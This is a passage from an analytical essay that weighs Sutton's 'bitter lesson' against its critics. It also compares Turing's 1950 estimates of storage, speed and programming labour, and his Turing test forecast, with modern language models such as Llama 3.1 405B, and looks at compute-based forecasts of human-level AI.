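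The built-in knowledge helps at first, and researchers enjoy seeing their own understanding at work. Later the program stops improving, and the knowledge hinders further progress. A program that had looked crude then overtakes it, because the cruder program improves as computers become more powerful. Sutton names two kinds of technique that improve in this way: search, in which a program calculates the consequences of many options, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to data or experience.

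Sutton concedes that a researcher could in principle use both knowledge and computation, but he thinks they conflict in practice. Time spent on one is time taken from the other, people grow attached to their approach, and human knowledge tends to complicate a program until it can no longer make good use of a faster machine.

Most of the argument depends on that last reason. Suppose built-in knowledge is worth a factor *k* in computing power, so that a program without it needs *k* times as much calculation to do equally well. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every *T* years, the rival catches up after:

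T × log₂ k years

If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a program whose built-in knowledge gives it a thousandfold advantage keeps its lead for about 20 years. This assumes that the program gains nothing from faster machines. If it gains as much as its rival, it stays ahead for good. Cheaper computing therefore favours general methods only where knowledge stops helping.

Sutton's complaint is also a little unfair to the researchers of 1960 to 1990. By Moravec's account, their computing power stayed about the same throughout, so those who planned for a fixed amount correctly predicted what they would have.

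### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton's first case is Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue relied on massive search, which dismayed most computer-chess researchers because they had tried to use human understanding of the game. Sutton writes that they "were not good losers" and objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play. He uses the case to show that human understanding of a subject can matter less than calculation, and that specialists resist this conclusion.

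The chess evidence is more mixed than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue's chips scored each position on some 8,000 features, and a grandmaster helped its designers tune the scoring. Stockfish 8, which needed far less computing power than Deep Blue to play at Kasparov's level, also scored positions by human-written rules. Its developers did not add a neural network to score positions until 2020. For more than twenty years after Deep Blue's match, the strongest chess programs combined deep search with hand-built knowledge, which continued to improve their play.

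Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Programmers first used knowledge of the game to avoid searching, which Sutton thinks proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search on a large scale. Much like Samuel's checkers program, the Go programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is. Sutton argues that learning resembles search because both let a programmer turn a huge amount of calculation into skill.

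Sutton's example from speech recognition is a competition that DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in their knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states, each likely to produce certain sounds. Sutton reports that the statistical methods won and gradually took over all of language processing, and that deep learning later continued the trend with even less human knowledge and more computation. The competition's result was less clear-cut, because its best performer, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, relied on both human knowledge and computation. It compiled its builders' knowledge of pronunciation and grammar into one large network and then searched that network. Trained statistical models made their decisive gains in the 1980s.

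The last case is computer vision, where early researchers had programs look for edges or for simple solid shapes called generalised cylinders. Later researchers used SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing small patches of an image. By 2019 neural networks had replaced all of these methods. Sutton says the networks use only convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and a few similar assumptions.

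Sutton also concludes from these cases that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". In his view, researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects or other agents, and build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such things for itself. Cyc, which he does not mention, fits the first part of his account well. Lenat's team wrote down common sense for decades, but the program never reached the point at which it was supposed to start learning for itself.

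### Where Sutton and the founders differ

Sutton and the founders agree that methods matter. Minsky wrote in 1961 that faster hardware alone would not solve every problem, and Sutton does not claim that it would. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says researchers do need "fancy algorithms", provided these scale with computation. Many readers took Sutton to mean that scale is all anyone needs. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) disputes that reading, arguing that scale is necessary but cannot by itself explain recent progress.

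Shannon, Minsky, Newell and Simon thought a good program avoided most of the search because someone had given it a way to tell which options were worth examining, whereas Sutton thinks a good program turns additional calculation into better results. These standards can rank the same programs in opposite order. Bernstein's selective chess program was a sensible design for an IBM 704, but on faster machines, programs that considered nearly every move later did better.

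An earlier generation of researchers called search and learning "weak methods" because they used only general principles, and called methods that drew on human knowledge strong. In 2025 Sutton said that the weak methods had "just totally won".

The Dartmouth proposal called for programmers to get more out of existing computers, while Sutton wants them to write for computers that do not exist yet. He does not tell them to wait for those computers, but he would accept a method that performs worse today if it will gain more from the next machine. McCarthy differs most from Sutton. He blamed heavy calculation on poor understanding of the problem, whereas Sutton thinks researchers have wasted a great deal of time trying to avoid such calculation.

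Sutton's argument counts against the kind of program most of the founders looked for, and against the hope that it would run on the machines they had. It doesn't contradict their claim that the program was missing, since nobody in 1956 had written one that would have become intelligent on a large enough computer.

### Turing's pupil and Sutton's

Of the founders, Turing is closest to Sutton. When Sutton explains what he wants, he quotes Turing's 1947 wish for a machine that can learn from experience. Like Turing with his child machine, he wants to build in only the means of learning. Karpathy, who rebuilt the 1989 digit-reading network, also describes Sutton's ideal as Turing's child machine in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), meaning a system that learns by interacting with the world, without first imitating web pages.

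Turing wanted a machine that learns because it would save programmers' labour, whereas Sutton wants one because it can use as much computation as is available.

Turing also relied on a human teacher, which Sutton thinks gives teaching too large a part. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that infants wave their hands about and see what happens, and that nobody gives them examples of the right movements. He regards school, which comes much later, as an exception. Patel objects that people cannot work out for themselves how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, and have to copy their elders. Sutton accepts this but calls such copying a small addition to trial and error.

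Sutton has an answer to Turing's worry that a reward carries at most one bit. The agent he describes learns what to do from rewards, but it also learns a "transition model", a set of beliefs about what will follow from each action, which it can check against everything it sees and hears. A child who drops a cup learns something about cups whether or not anyone scolds him. Sutton also points out that a digital pupil needs to be educated only once, because its owner can copy it. That would remove much of the teaching in Turing's plan, although an experimenter who changed the design of the child machine would still have to educate the new version.

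### Brooks's reply

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied with *A Better Lesson*. He argued that general methods still require human ingenuity, but in different places. People design each network's structure and training procedure. They also collect and label enormous sets of examples, which Brooks considered just as much a way of building in knowledge as writing a rule.

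Brooks's main example was convolution. Engineers build it into networks because they know that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture. This greatly reduces how much a network has to learn, and it is why the digit-reading network of 1989 had so few separate numbers to adjust. Brooks thought that a network that had to learn this principle from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

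A 2020 experiment at Google partly supported Sutton. A team trained a Transformer to classify images without convolution. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, and as well or better after about 300 million. So building in convolution helped a lot, as Brooks said, but a few hundred times more data made up for its absence. The Transformer was also designed by people, but it is more general than a convolutional network.

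Brooks also thought that networks lacked knowledge they needed. One trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour under different lighting. He doubted that tens of millions of training images would teach a network to do this, and he saw no reason not to build the ability in.

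His remaining objections were about data, money, power and the pace of chip improvement. A person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs a great many, and only very large companies could afford to train the largest networks. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, 125 times as much as a brain. Some computer architects told him that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty, which would undermine Sutton's first premise. Graphics chips have since improved much faster than that, but developers have also spent far more on each training run. Budgets cannot grow forever, and Sutton's argument relies on falling prices.

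Gary Marcus made a similar point about game programs before Sutton wrote. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had announced that AlphaZero mastered Go without human knowledge. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) observed that AlphaZero's designers had still built in convolution and a form of tree search, and guessed that it would have done worse without them. Convolution supports his point, but tree search is a weaker example because search is one of the two things Sutton tells people to build in.

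Much of this dispute is about what counts as knowledge. A commenter on Brooks's post proposed testing whether the built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution mostly passes, but a fixed list of edge detectors fails because it excludes better detectors that a network could learn. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes knowing a subject from concentrating on it. As computing power grows, people may need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

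### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many developers of language models cite Sutton's essay to justify training them on ever more text with ever more computation. Karpathy says that they routinely ask whether a proposed method is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will automatically benefit from additional computation. Sutton is not convinced that language models are.

Sutton told Patel that language models clearly use massive computation but also rely on large amounts of human knowledge. Adding more knowledge makes them better, which "feels good", but he thinks researchers have made the mistake of relying on it before. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. He also argues that text shows a machine what a person said in some situation, but not what happens when the machine itself acts. In his view, a language model cannot be surprised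 by events and learn from the surprise, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change while people use it.

Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for that kind of learning. Sutton answered that in each of his historical cases, researchers could have started with human knowledge and then added methods that scale. He said this had always turned out badly in practice, and speculated that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

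Patel gave a fuller reply that October in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He first put Sutton's case in terms of compute, saying that developers spend most of a language model's compute running it for users, when it learns nothing, and so waste most of that compute by Sutton's own standard. But Patel did not accept that human text leads to a dead end. He compared it to fossil fuel, which is not renewable but took industry from water wheels to solar panels. Developers had used reinforcement learning to produce models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thought they could not have done this without first training the models on human writing.

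Sutton and Patel both cite two Go programs, AlphaGo and AlphaZero. AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, while AlphaZero started from scratch and played better. Sutton takes this as proof that human examples hold a program back. Patel replies that AlphaGo was already superhuman, so the human games had not stopped it from reaching that level. Patel's reading seems better for deciding how to first build a very capable system, and Sutton's for judging which kind of system will be best in the end.

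Karpathy doubts that Go shows much about the wider world, since it is a simple, closed environment. He also disputes the comparison with animals. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, so it cannot have learned to run from nothing. Most of that ability comes from evolution, and Karpathy calls training on internet text "our crappy evolution", a practical way for a network to avoid starting from scratch. But the genome is too small to hold much detailed knowledge. Natural selection preserves about 6 × 10^8 bits of it, and even if all of them described the brain, there would be one bit for every 170,000 of the 10^14 synapses. An animal must therefore inherit mostly a compact plan for growing and learning, which is closer than a library of text to what Sutton wants to build in.

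In the Sequoia interview, Sutton concluded that language models are both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They improved enormously because they could scale, but he now expects the finite supply of human text to hold them back. Developers hope to get round the shortage with synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton calls this "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Khurram Javed, his former student, adds that someone has to decide which synthetic data are good. To build a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, experts must first work out what data would teach it that skill.

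The interviewer, Sonya Huang, noted that some newer self-driving systems have learned largely in simulation. Javed answered by asking how many engineers it had taken to build and correct the simulator. Brooks made the same argument in 2019, that the human work had only moved, and Sutton's side now uses it against language models. *Understanding the World Through Action* (2021) also observes that learning without human labels still takes a good deal of human insight to set up. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet.

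According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton thinks discovery takes three steps: producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. A model that only generates text lacks the second step. But he accepts that systems which can check their results are capable of true discovery. His examples include AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, and Claude Code, which writes programs that can be tested. Developers of language models have been adding such checks for some time, so the two sides now disagree less.

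### Sutton's own missing program

By 2026 Sutton was describing the state of AI much as the founders had. In July he and Javed founded the company Oak Lab, and BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes his view that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs "fundamentally new ideas". The company's goal is an agent with a trillion adjustable numbers that learns and plans on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that today's memory chips would probably use more than that just to store the numbers. Sutton thinks the agent might be possible now on 2,000 watts, and that ten years of Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, would provide the hundredfold improvement still needed. His arithmetic is right for ten years, but over the five years that he and Javed also mention, the gain would be only tenfold.

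Sutton thinks the obstacle is continual learning. When a network trains on one new example at a time, the changes tend to destroy what it learned before. He proposes having the network learn a separate rate of change for each connection, so that most connections hardly move. A second method, continual backpropagation, keeps adding units with random connections during training, because ordinary training uses up the variety that a network starts with. In a May 2026 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason he could not show his design working on a large scale.

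The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) also reports his guess that the core of an intelligent agent might fit in "something like five pages of code". At 2,500 characters a page, that is about 100,000 bits, a ten-thousandth of the store Turing wanted. Turing could have written that much code in a hundred days if he had known what to write. Sutton therefore believes the program is short, the machines are nearly ready and people lack the right idea. His evidence for this is about as strong as McCarthy's was for his version, since neither could point to a working program.

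### What would count against the thesis

Sutton told Patel that his lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", and that it need not hold for the next seventy years. Evidence can therefore count against it, but the phrase "in the long run" makes this difficult, because a defender can always say that a hand-built method that is ahead today will lose later.

Sutton also chose his cases from fields in which general methods had already won. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, objected that games, speech recognition and object classification are closed-ended, whereas common sense is open-ended. Language models have since weakened this objection, because they handle open-ended conversation far better than Cyc did. But they learned from human text, so they are poor evidence that a machine can do without human knowledge.

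Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson* cites two attempts to test the thesis. One looked at twenty years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference and found strong adherence to Sutton's principles. This shows what researchers adopted, and fashion may have influenced their choices. The other found that general techniques for keeping a network's training stable improved reinforcement learning much more than techniques designed specifically for it. The second study is closer to a real test because it compares results, but it covers only one family of methods.

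A better test would compare a knowledge-based method with a general one at several levels of compute. If Sutton is right, the general method should do worse at low compute but overtake the other at a level people can afford. The image experiments with and without convolution show this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute also supports him.

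Weather forecasting is a harder case for Sutton's argument. Forecasters built the equations of physics into their programs, and those programs improved for decades as computers got faster, so this human knowledge remained useful as computing power grew. In 2023 DeepMind's learned model GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on most measures. But it had trained on decades of past weather that scientists had reconstructed with the help of a physics-based model.

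The thesis would be in doubt if researchers in some field applied vastly more compute to general methods and the methods built on human knowledge kept their lead. Language models are the most important test. If agents that learn only from experience get comparable compute and still cannot overtake systems that began with human text, then human knowledge will have kept helping where Sutton expects it to get in the way. Continued progress by language models would not be enough to refute him, since he agrees that they scale.

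The price of computation could also stop falling. Researchers would then have a fixed amount of computation to work with, and by Sutton's reasoning, adding more human knowledge would be one of the few ways left to improve a program.

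## Turing's figures compared with language models

Language models have passed for people in five minutes of typed conversation, as Turing forecast, so we can now check the numbers he gave in 1950 against programs that can do this.

### Five minutes with two witnesses

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the games in early 2025 with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had at most five minutes to decide which was the person. A typical conversation had eight messages, none longer than 300 characters.

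The machines were two of the strongest language models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, along with OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. Each language model started with a prompt, a set of written instructions. The short prompt stated that the model was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and included the rules and some recent news. A longer one added the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and the two main models after testing five prompts and seven models.

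They report how often each machine won. Turing put his forecast the other way round, as the interrogator's chance of being right, which he expected to be no more than 70 per cent. On his scale the results are:

| Machine witness | Students who were right (%) | Online volunteers who were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 55 | 35 |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 72 | 58 |
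| Llama 3.1 405B, short prompt | 74 | 53 |
| ELIZA | 82 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 83 | 75 |

With the persona, both models far exceeded Turing's forecast, about 25 years after the date he had in mind. With the short prompt, they met it against the online volunteers and narrowly missed it against the students, who could ask one another about campus slang and lunch spots.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new volunteers and a fixed fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The conversations were nearly three times as long, but interrogators were right only 41 per cent of the time against GPT-5 and 44 per cent against Llama, compared with 83 per cent against ELIZA.

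### How low the bar was

ELIZA came close to Turing's forecast, fooling 20 of the 73 online volunteers who faced it when 22 would have been enough. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the original at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for an IBM computer with about 1.2 million bits of fast store, roughly a thousandth of what Turing asked for. In 2014 another rule-based program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 10 of 30 judges at an event organised by the University of Reading. That met the literal terms of the forecast, but few researchers thought it had solved Turing's problem.

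*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70 per cent figure was a prediction about the year 2000, separate from the criterion of the game. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance, which is 50 per cent. ELIZA clearly fails by this standard, and Llama with the persona passes. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human nearly three times in four, so they could tell the two witnesses apart but were wrong about which was the person. Jones and Bergen explain that a witness wins by matching the interrogator's idea of a human being. They wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

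The interrogators rarely asked the questions Turing had imagined, about sonnets, sums and chess. Small talk came up in 61 per cent of games and questions of knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Interrogators who typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions were the most accurate, but few did so. Jones and Bergen gave no feedback between rounds and offered no reward for accuracy. An expert with practice and money at stake would probably do better, although Turing specified an average interrogator.

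Other tests are less decisive. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with one partner. Players who were paired with a machine identified it correctly 60 per cent of the time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models, all of whom also acted as judges. Judges sometimes took a model for a person, but there were too few participants for the rate to mean much. In the largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests on 37 AI systems with 1,916 human judges and found that the systems had not fully closed the gap with people. Half of the six tasks involved pictures, which Turing had excluded from his estimate by specifying a blind opponent.

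The persona's effect bears most directly on the founders' belief. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games with the short prompt and 73 per cent with the persona, on the same hardware with the same parameters. In that respect the machine was capable enough and lacked only instructions, though these were in plain English. Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona does not undermine the result, because every AI system needs some programming, ELIZA included. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. Turing seems to have hoped for more, as he thought that a machine prepared by teaching would deal with human fallibility naturally, without special "coaching".

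### 10^9 bits and 6.5 × 10^12

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but the size of Llama 3.1 405B is in its name. It has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and Meta released them at 16 bits each:

405 × 10^9 × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10^12 bits

Llama won the imitation game with 6.5 × 10^12 bits, about 6,500 times Turing's figure, but this does not show that a machine needs so many. Jones and Bergen were looking for the models that did best, not the smallest that could win. Llama can also write computer programs and answer questions in several languages, which hardly any interrogator asked it to do.

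Developers can also shrink a model after training by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, usually with little loss of accuracy. That would bring Llama 3.1 405B down to about 1.6 × 10^12 bits. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) describes experiments on 4-bit versions of two smaller Llama 3.1 models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, which take up about 280 and 32 times the storage Turing estimated. If the 8-billion-parameter model could win the imitation game with a good persona, his estimate would be off by a factor of about 30.

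Turing's store of 10^9 bits would hold 250 million parameters at 4 bits each, or 62 million at 16 bits. The real limit is a little lower because the store, which Turing compared to a clerk's paper, has to hold calculations as well as the rule book.

Models of about that size exist. In August 2025 Google released Gemma 3 270M, with 270 million parameters, for narrow jobs such as sorting messages or pulling names out of text. It follows simple instructions, but Google said it had not designed the model for complex conversation. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a complete recipe that Karpathy published for a small chatbot. Training it takes about four hours on rented computers and costs about $100. The resulting model has some 560 million parameters, a little over twice as many as would fit in Turing's store, and can hold an almost coherent conversation. Karpathy compared talking to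 it with talking to a kindergartener. This is close to Turing's idea of a child machine, except that this model has already been trained. According to the *nanochat* documentation, a version with 1.9 billion parameters, which costs about $800 to train, beats OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 but falls far short of GPT-5.

A model that conversed like a small child would not pass for an adult under serious questioning. It might do better in five minutes of small talk, with short messages and a persona that excused its ignorance, as Goostman's did. Jones and Bergen's main studies included no language model of that size. In their results, ELIZA was too simple to pass and Llama was large enough, and Turing's figure lies between the two.

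### A token every eight months

Turing thought that machines probably did not need to be any faster. A language model produces text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word, and for each token it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The totals in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* match this estimate. The 70-billion-parameter model used 2.18 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP) to process 1.56 billion tokens, or 2.0 FLOP per parameter per token.

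To keep up with a teleprinter typist's six characters a second, or one and a half tokens, Llama 3.1 405B needs:

2 × 405 × 10^9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP a second

This figure is almost exactly Moravec's 1976 estimate for the whole nervous system, about a hundredth of his 1998 estimate and about a thousandth of Carlsmith's. That gives some support to the reply that a machine might converse with far less computation than a brain uses. But for Turing to be right, the reduction would have to be much larger. Even if each of an IBM 704's 39,000 instructions a second counts as one FLOP, the machine is about thirty million times too slow for Llama and would take about eight months to produce each token.

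A language model with 250 million parameters needs 5 × 10^8 FLOP per token, so the IBM 704 would take about three and a half hours to produce each token and two days for a ten-word reply. Even if it had enough memory to hold the model, which it did not, it would be about 19,000 times too slow for the imitation game.

A good index could have spared Turing's machine most of its reading, but an ordinary neural network uses every parameter for every token, so a larger store means proportionally more calculation. Turing's two requirements were therefore less separate than he thought, at least for the kind of program that has succeeded. Some newer models come closer to using an index, since only a fraction of their parameters are active for any one token, and *UberWeb* (2026) counts only that fraction when it estimates their compute.

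Today's machines can reply too quickly to pass as human. In Jones and Bergen's test, each AI witness therefore waited before sending a message, and waited longer when the messages were longer.

### What the education cost

Training is far more expensive. For each token in the training text, the computer does about 2 FLOP per parameter to make its prediction and about 4 more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With N parameters and D tokens, the compute C is roughly:

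C ≈ 6ND

*AdditiveLLM* (2025) gives the training set of Llama 3 as 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, takes 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An IBM 704 would need about 30 trillion years to do this, roughly two thousand times the age of the universe.

A model that fits in Turing's store takes much less compute to train, but training it would still have been hopeless in his lifetime. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates the best balance between model size and training text for a given amount of compute. A model of 400 million parameters should get 8 or 9 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Scaling down to 250 million parameters gives about 5 billion tokens and 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or between six and seven million years on an IBM 704. Google used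 much more compute for a model of nearly this size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists a version of Google's LaMDA with 262 million parameters and 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take the 704 about 340 million years. Better methods have since lowered these figures, but hardly by a factor of a million.

Developers now train small models on far more text than the 2022 balance recommends, because a small model is cheap to run. *UberWeb* lists Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with a billion parameters, at 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is more than three hundred times what the 2022 estimate would give a model of its size. According to *AdditiveLLM*, its training also drew on the outputs of Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which Meta had to train first. Developers are in effect using more training compute to reduce storage. If someone does fit a convincing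 conversationalist into 10^9 bits, finding it will probably have taken a great deal of calculation on much larger machines, so a low storage figure would not support the belief that the computers of the 1950s were enough.

Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Llama's 15 trillion training tokens are about 11 trillion words. A person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, so Llama was trained on as many words as 11,000 to 110,000 people encounter growing up. A model small enough to fit in Turing's store would be trained on 5 billion tokens, or as many words as 4 to 40 people encounter. That is much closer to his assumption, but nobody would expect such a model to talk like an adult.

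### Two hundred lines

Turing's estimate of the programming labour was too high by a much larger factor than any of his others, if the code alone counts as the program. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, published a program of 200 lines in February 2026 that trains a small language model and then runs it. It contains everything the method needs:

- a set of documents to learn from, and a routine that cuts them into tokens
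- a routine that works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error
- a neural network similar to GPT-2
- the rule for adjusting the parameters
- the loop that does the training and the loop that generates text

At thirty characters a line, 200 lines of code are about 48,000 bits. Turing wrote a thousand bits a day, so he could have typed them in seven weeks if he had known what to type. He expected sixty people to write 10^9 bits, about 21,000 times as many.

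This program trains a model with only 4,192 parameters. The model learns from a list of names for about a minute on a laptop, then generates plausible new ones. Karpathy writes that "Everything else is just efficiency", which is true of the method, but nobody could train a chatbot without that efficiency. His chatbot code includes more of it and, according to *Build a ChatGPT Clone for $100* (2025), had about 8,300 lines and took up 334 kilobytes. That is 2.7 million bits, or about seven years' work at Turing's pace, compared with the 3,000 worker-years he estimated.

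Both programs also rely on software that other people wrote. The short one needs Python, and the chatbot also needs PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. Four million lines of thirty characters each would make about 10^9 bits, and PyTorch with the software it depends on is probably larger, so a count of every layer could reach Turing's figure. But that software makes calculation fast and convenient in general, and people wrote almost none of it for conversation. Writing the 200 lines directly in machine instructions would take perhaps ten times as many digits, or about sixteen months' work at Turing's pace.

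### Whether the parameters are part of the program

The code is tiny because training produces the parameters. Turing's 10^9 digits are comparable with Llama's 6.5 × 10^12 if the parameters count as part of the program, and with Karpathy's 48,000 if they do not.

Turing gave a good reason to count a language model's parameters as part of its program. After comparing the child's brain to a new notebook, he added that "Mechanism and writing are from our point of view almost synonymous." The same code also translates with one set of parameters, converses with another, and prints gibberish with random ones. On this view, the parameters are most of the program, and 6.5 × 10^12 is the right figure to use when comparing storage.

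A language model's parameters do not fit the usual idea of a program well, because nobody wrote them and nobody can read most of them. The computer multiplies by a parameter rather than obeying it like an instruction to add two numbers. Turing saw a similar difficulty in his own proposal, since readers might ask how a machine's rules could change as it learned if they were supposed to describe its behaviour completely. He answered that the rules that change are of a "less pretentious kind", valid only for a time, while others stay fixed, and he drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In a language model, the code that does the training and the multiplying stays fixed while the parameters change.

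The parameters count towards storage, because the machine has to hold them, but not towards labour, because no programmer typed them. Turing's estimate of sixty workers assumed that people would type the program at the pace he could think it out. Without this distinction, his estimate of the program's length could seem both far too high and far too low.

Some of the labour remained, though, because people wrote most of the text that Llama learned from. Typing 11 trillion words at 40 words a minute would take more than two million working years, several hundred times Turing's 3,000. The true total is lower because much of the text is repeated. The writers were sending letters, arguing and publishing recipes, with no thought of programming a machine, but Llama learned from their text most of what Lenat's team tried to write down by hand. Turing could not have known that so much writing would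 be available free.

Each of Turing's figures from 1950 can now go beside what language models needed:

| Turing's figure in 1950 | What language models needed | How firm the comparison is |
|---|---|---|
| By about 2000, an average interrogator is right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | In 2025, 24 to 31% against GPT-4.5 and 35 to 55% against Llama 3.1 405B, both with a persona | Firm that they met the forecast, but the bar is low: ELIZA nearly met it |
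| A store of 10^9 bits | 6.5 × 10^12 bits for Llama 3.1 405B, about 1.6 × 10^12 if rounded to 4 bits | Weak: an upper bound, with no test of the smallest model that would do |
| Probably no need for faster machines | About 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP a second for Llama, thirty million times an IBM 704; about 19,000 times a 704 for a model that fits in 10^9 bits | Firm for neural networks, but a different kind of program might need less |
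| Education takes about as much work as a child's | 15 trillion tokens for Llama, at least 11,000 upbringings' worth of words, and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Firm for Llama, but a smaller model needs much less |
| 10^9 digits of program, from sixty workers in fifty years | 48,000 bits for a minimal training program, 2.7 million for a simple chatbot | Firm for the labour of writing code, but it leaves out the parameters, the software underneath and the human text |

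## Forecasts based on computing power

Training compute can be calculated for a model that already exists, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Forecasters have tried to estimate how much compute a machine of human ability would need before anyone has built one. To predict when such a machine will arrive, they project how much compute people will be able to afford each year and find the year when the two amounts meet. Moravec (1998) stated the premise in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power."

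### Dividing a shortfall by a rate

Let S be the shortfall, meaning the compute a machine needs divided by the compute that a fixed budget buys today. Suppose the compute a dollar buys doubles every T_h years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every T_a years. The gap closes after:

t = log₂ S ÷ (1/T_h + 1/T_a)

Illustration: suppose the requirement is 10^4 times what the budget buys, which is 13.3 doublings. If hardware doubles every 2.5 years and algorithms double in efficiency every year, the two together provide 1.4 doublings a year:

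13.3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 9.5 years

Without algorithmic progress the same gap takes 13.3 ÷ 0.4, or about 33 years.

The forecast date depends more on the growth rates than on the size of the computing requirement. If the requirement is ten times larger than estimated, the date moves only 2.4 years later. If algorithms improve as slowly as hardware, doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years, it moves seven years later. A growing budget would bring the date nearer, but budgets cannot keep doubling for very long.

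On McCarthy's view, S is about 1, so its logarithm is about zero and the formula gives roughly today's date, whatever the rates. The real date depends on when somebody thinks of the program, and the formula has no term for that. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), McCarthy used to joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

### Moravec's moving date

Moravec's 2004 account lists his own forecasts over thirty years, which is unusually candid.

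| When he made the forecast | Operations a second needed | Who would pay | When the machine would be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | a project on the scale of Apollo, a few billion dollars | about ten years later |
| End of the 1970s | about the same | a laboratory with the budget of a weapons programme | about twenty years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | the buyer of a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
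| Late 1990s | 10^14 | the buyer of a $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

Moravec's forecast moved about 45 years later, mostly because he no longer expected anyone to spend much. In 1974 he estimated that the cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the hundredfold rise in his estimate of the computing power required accounts for ten years of the delay. Cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to a thousand, a factor of about three million, accounts for another 32.

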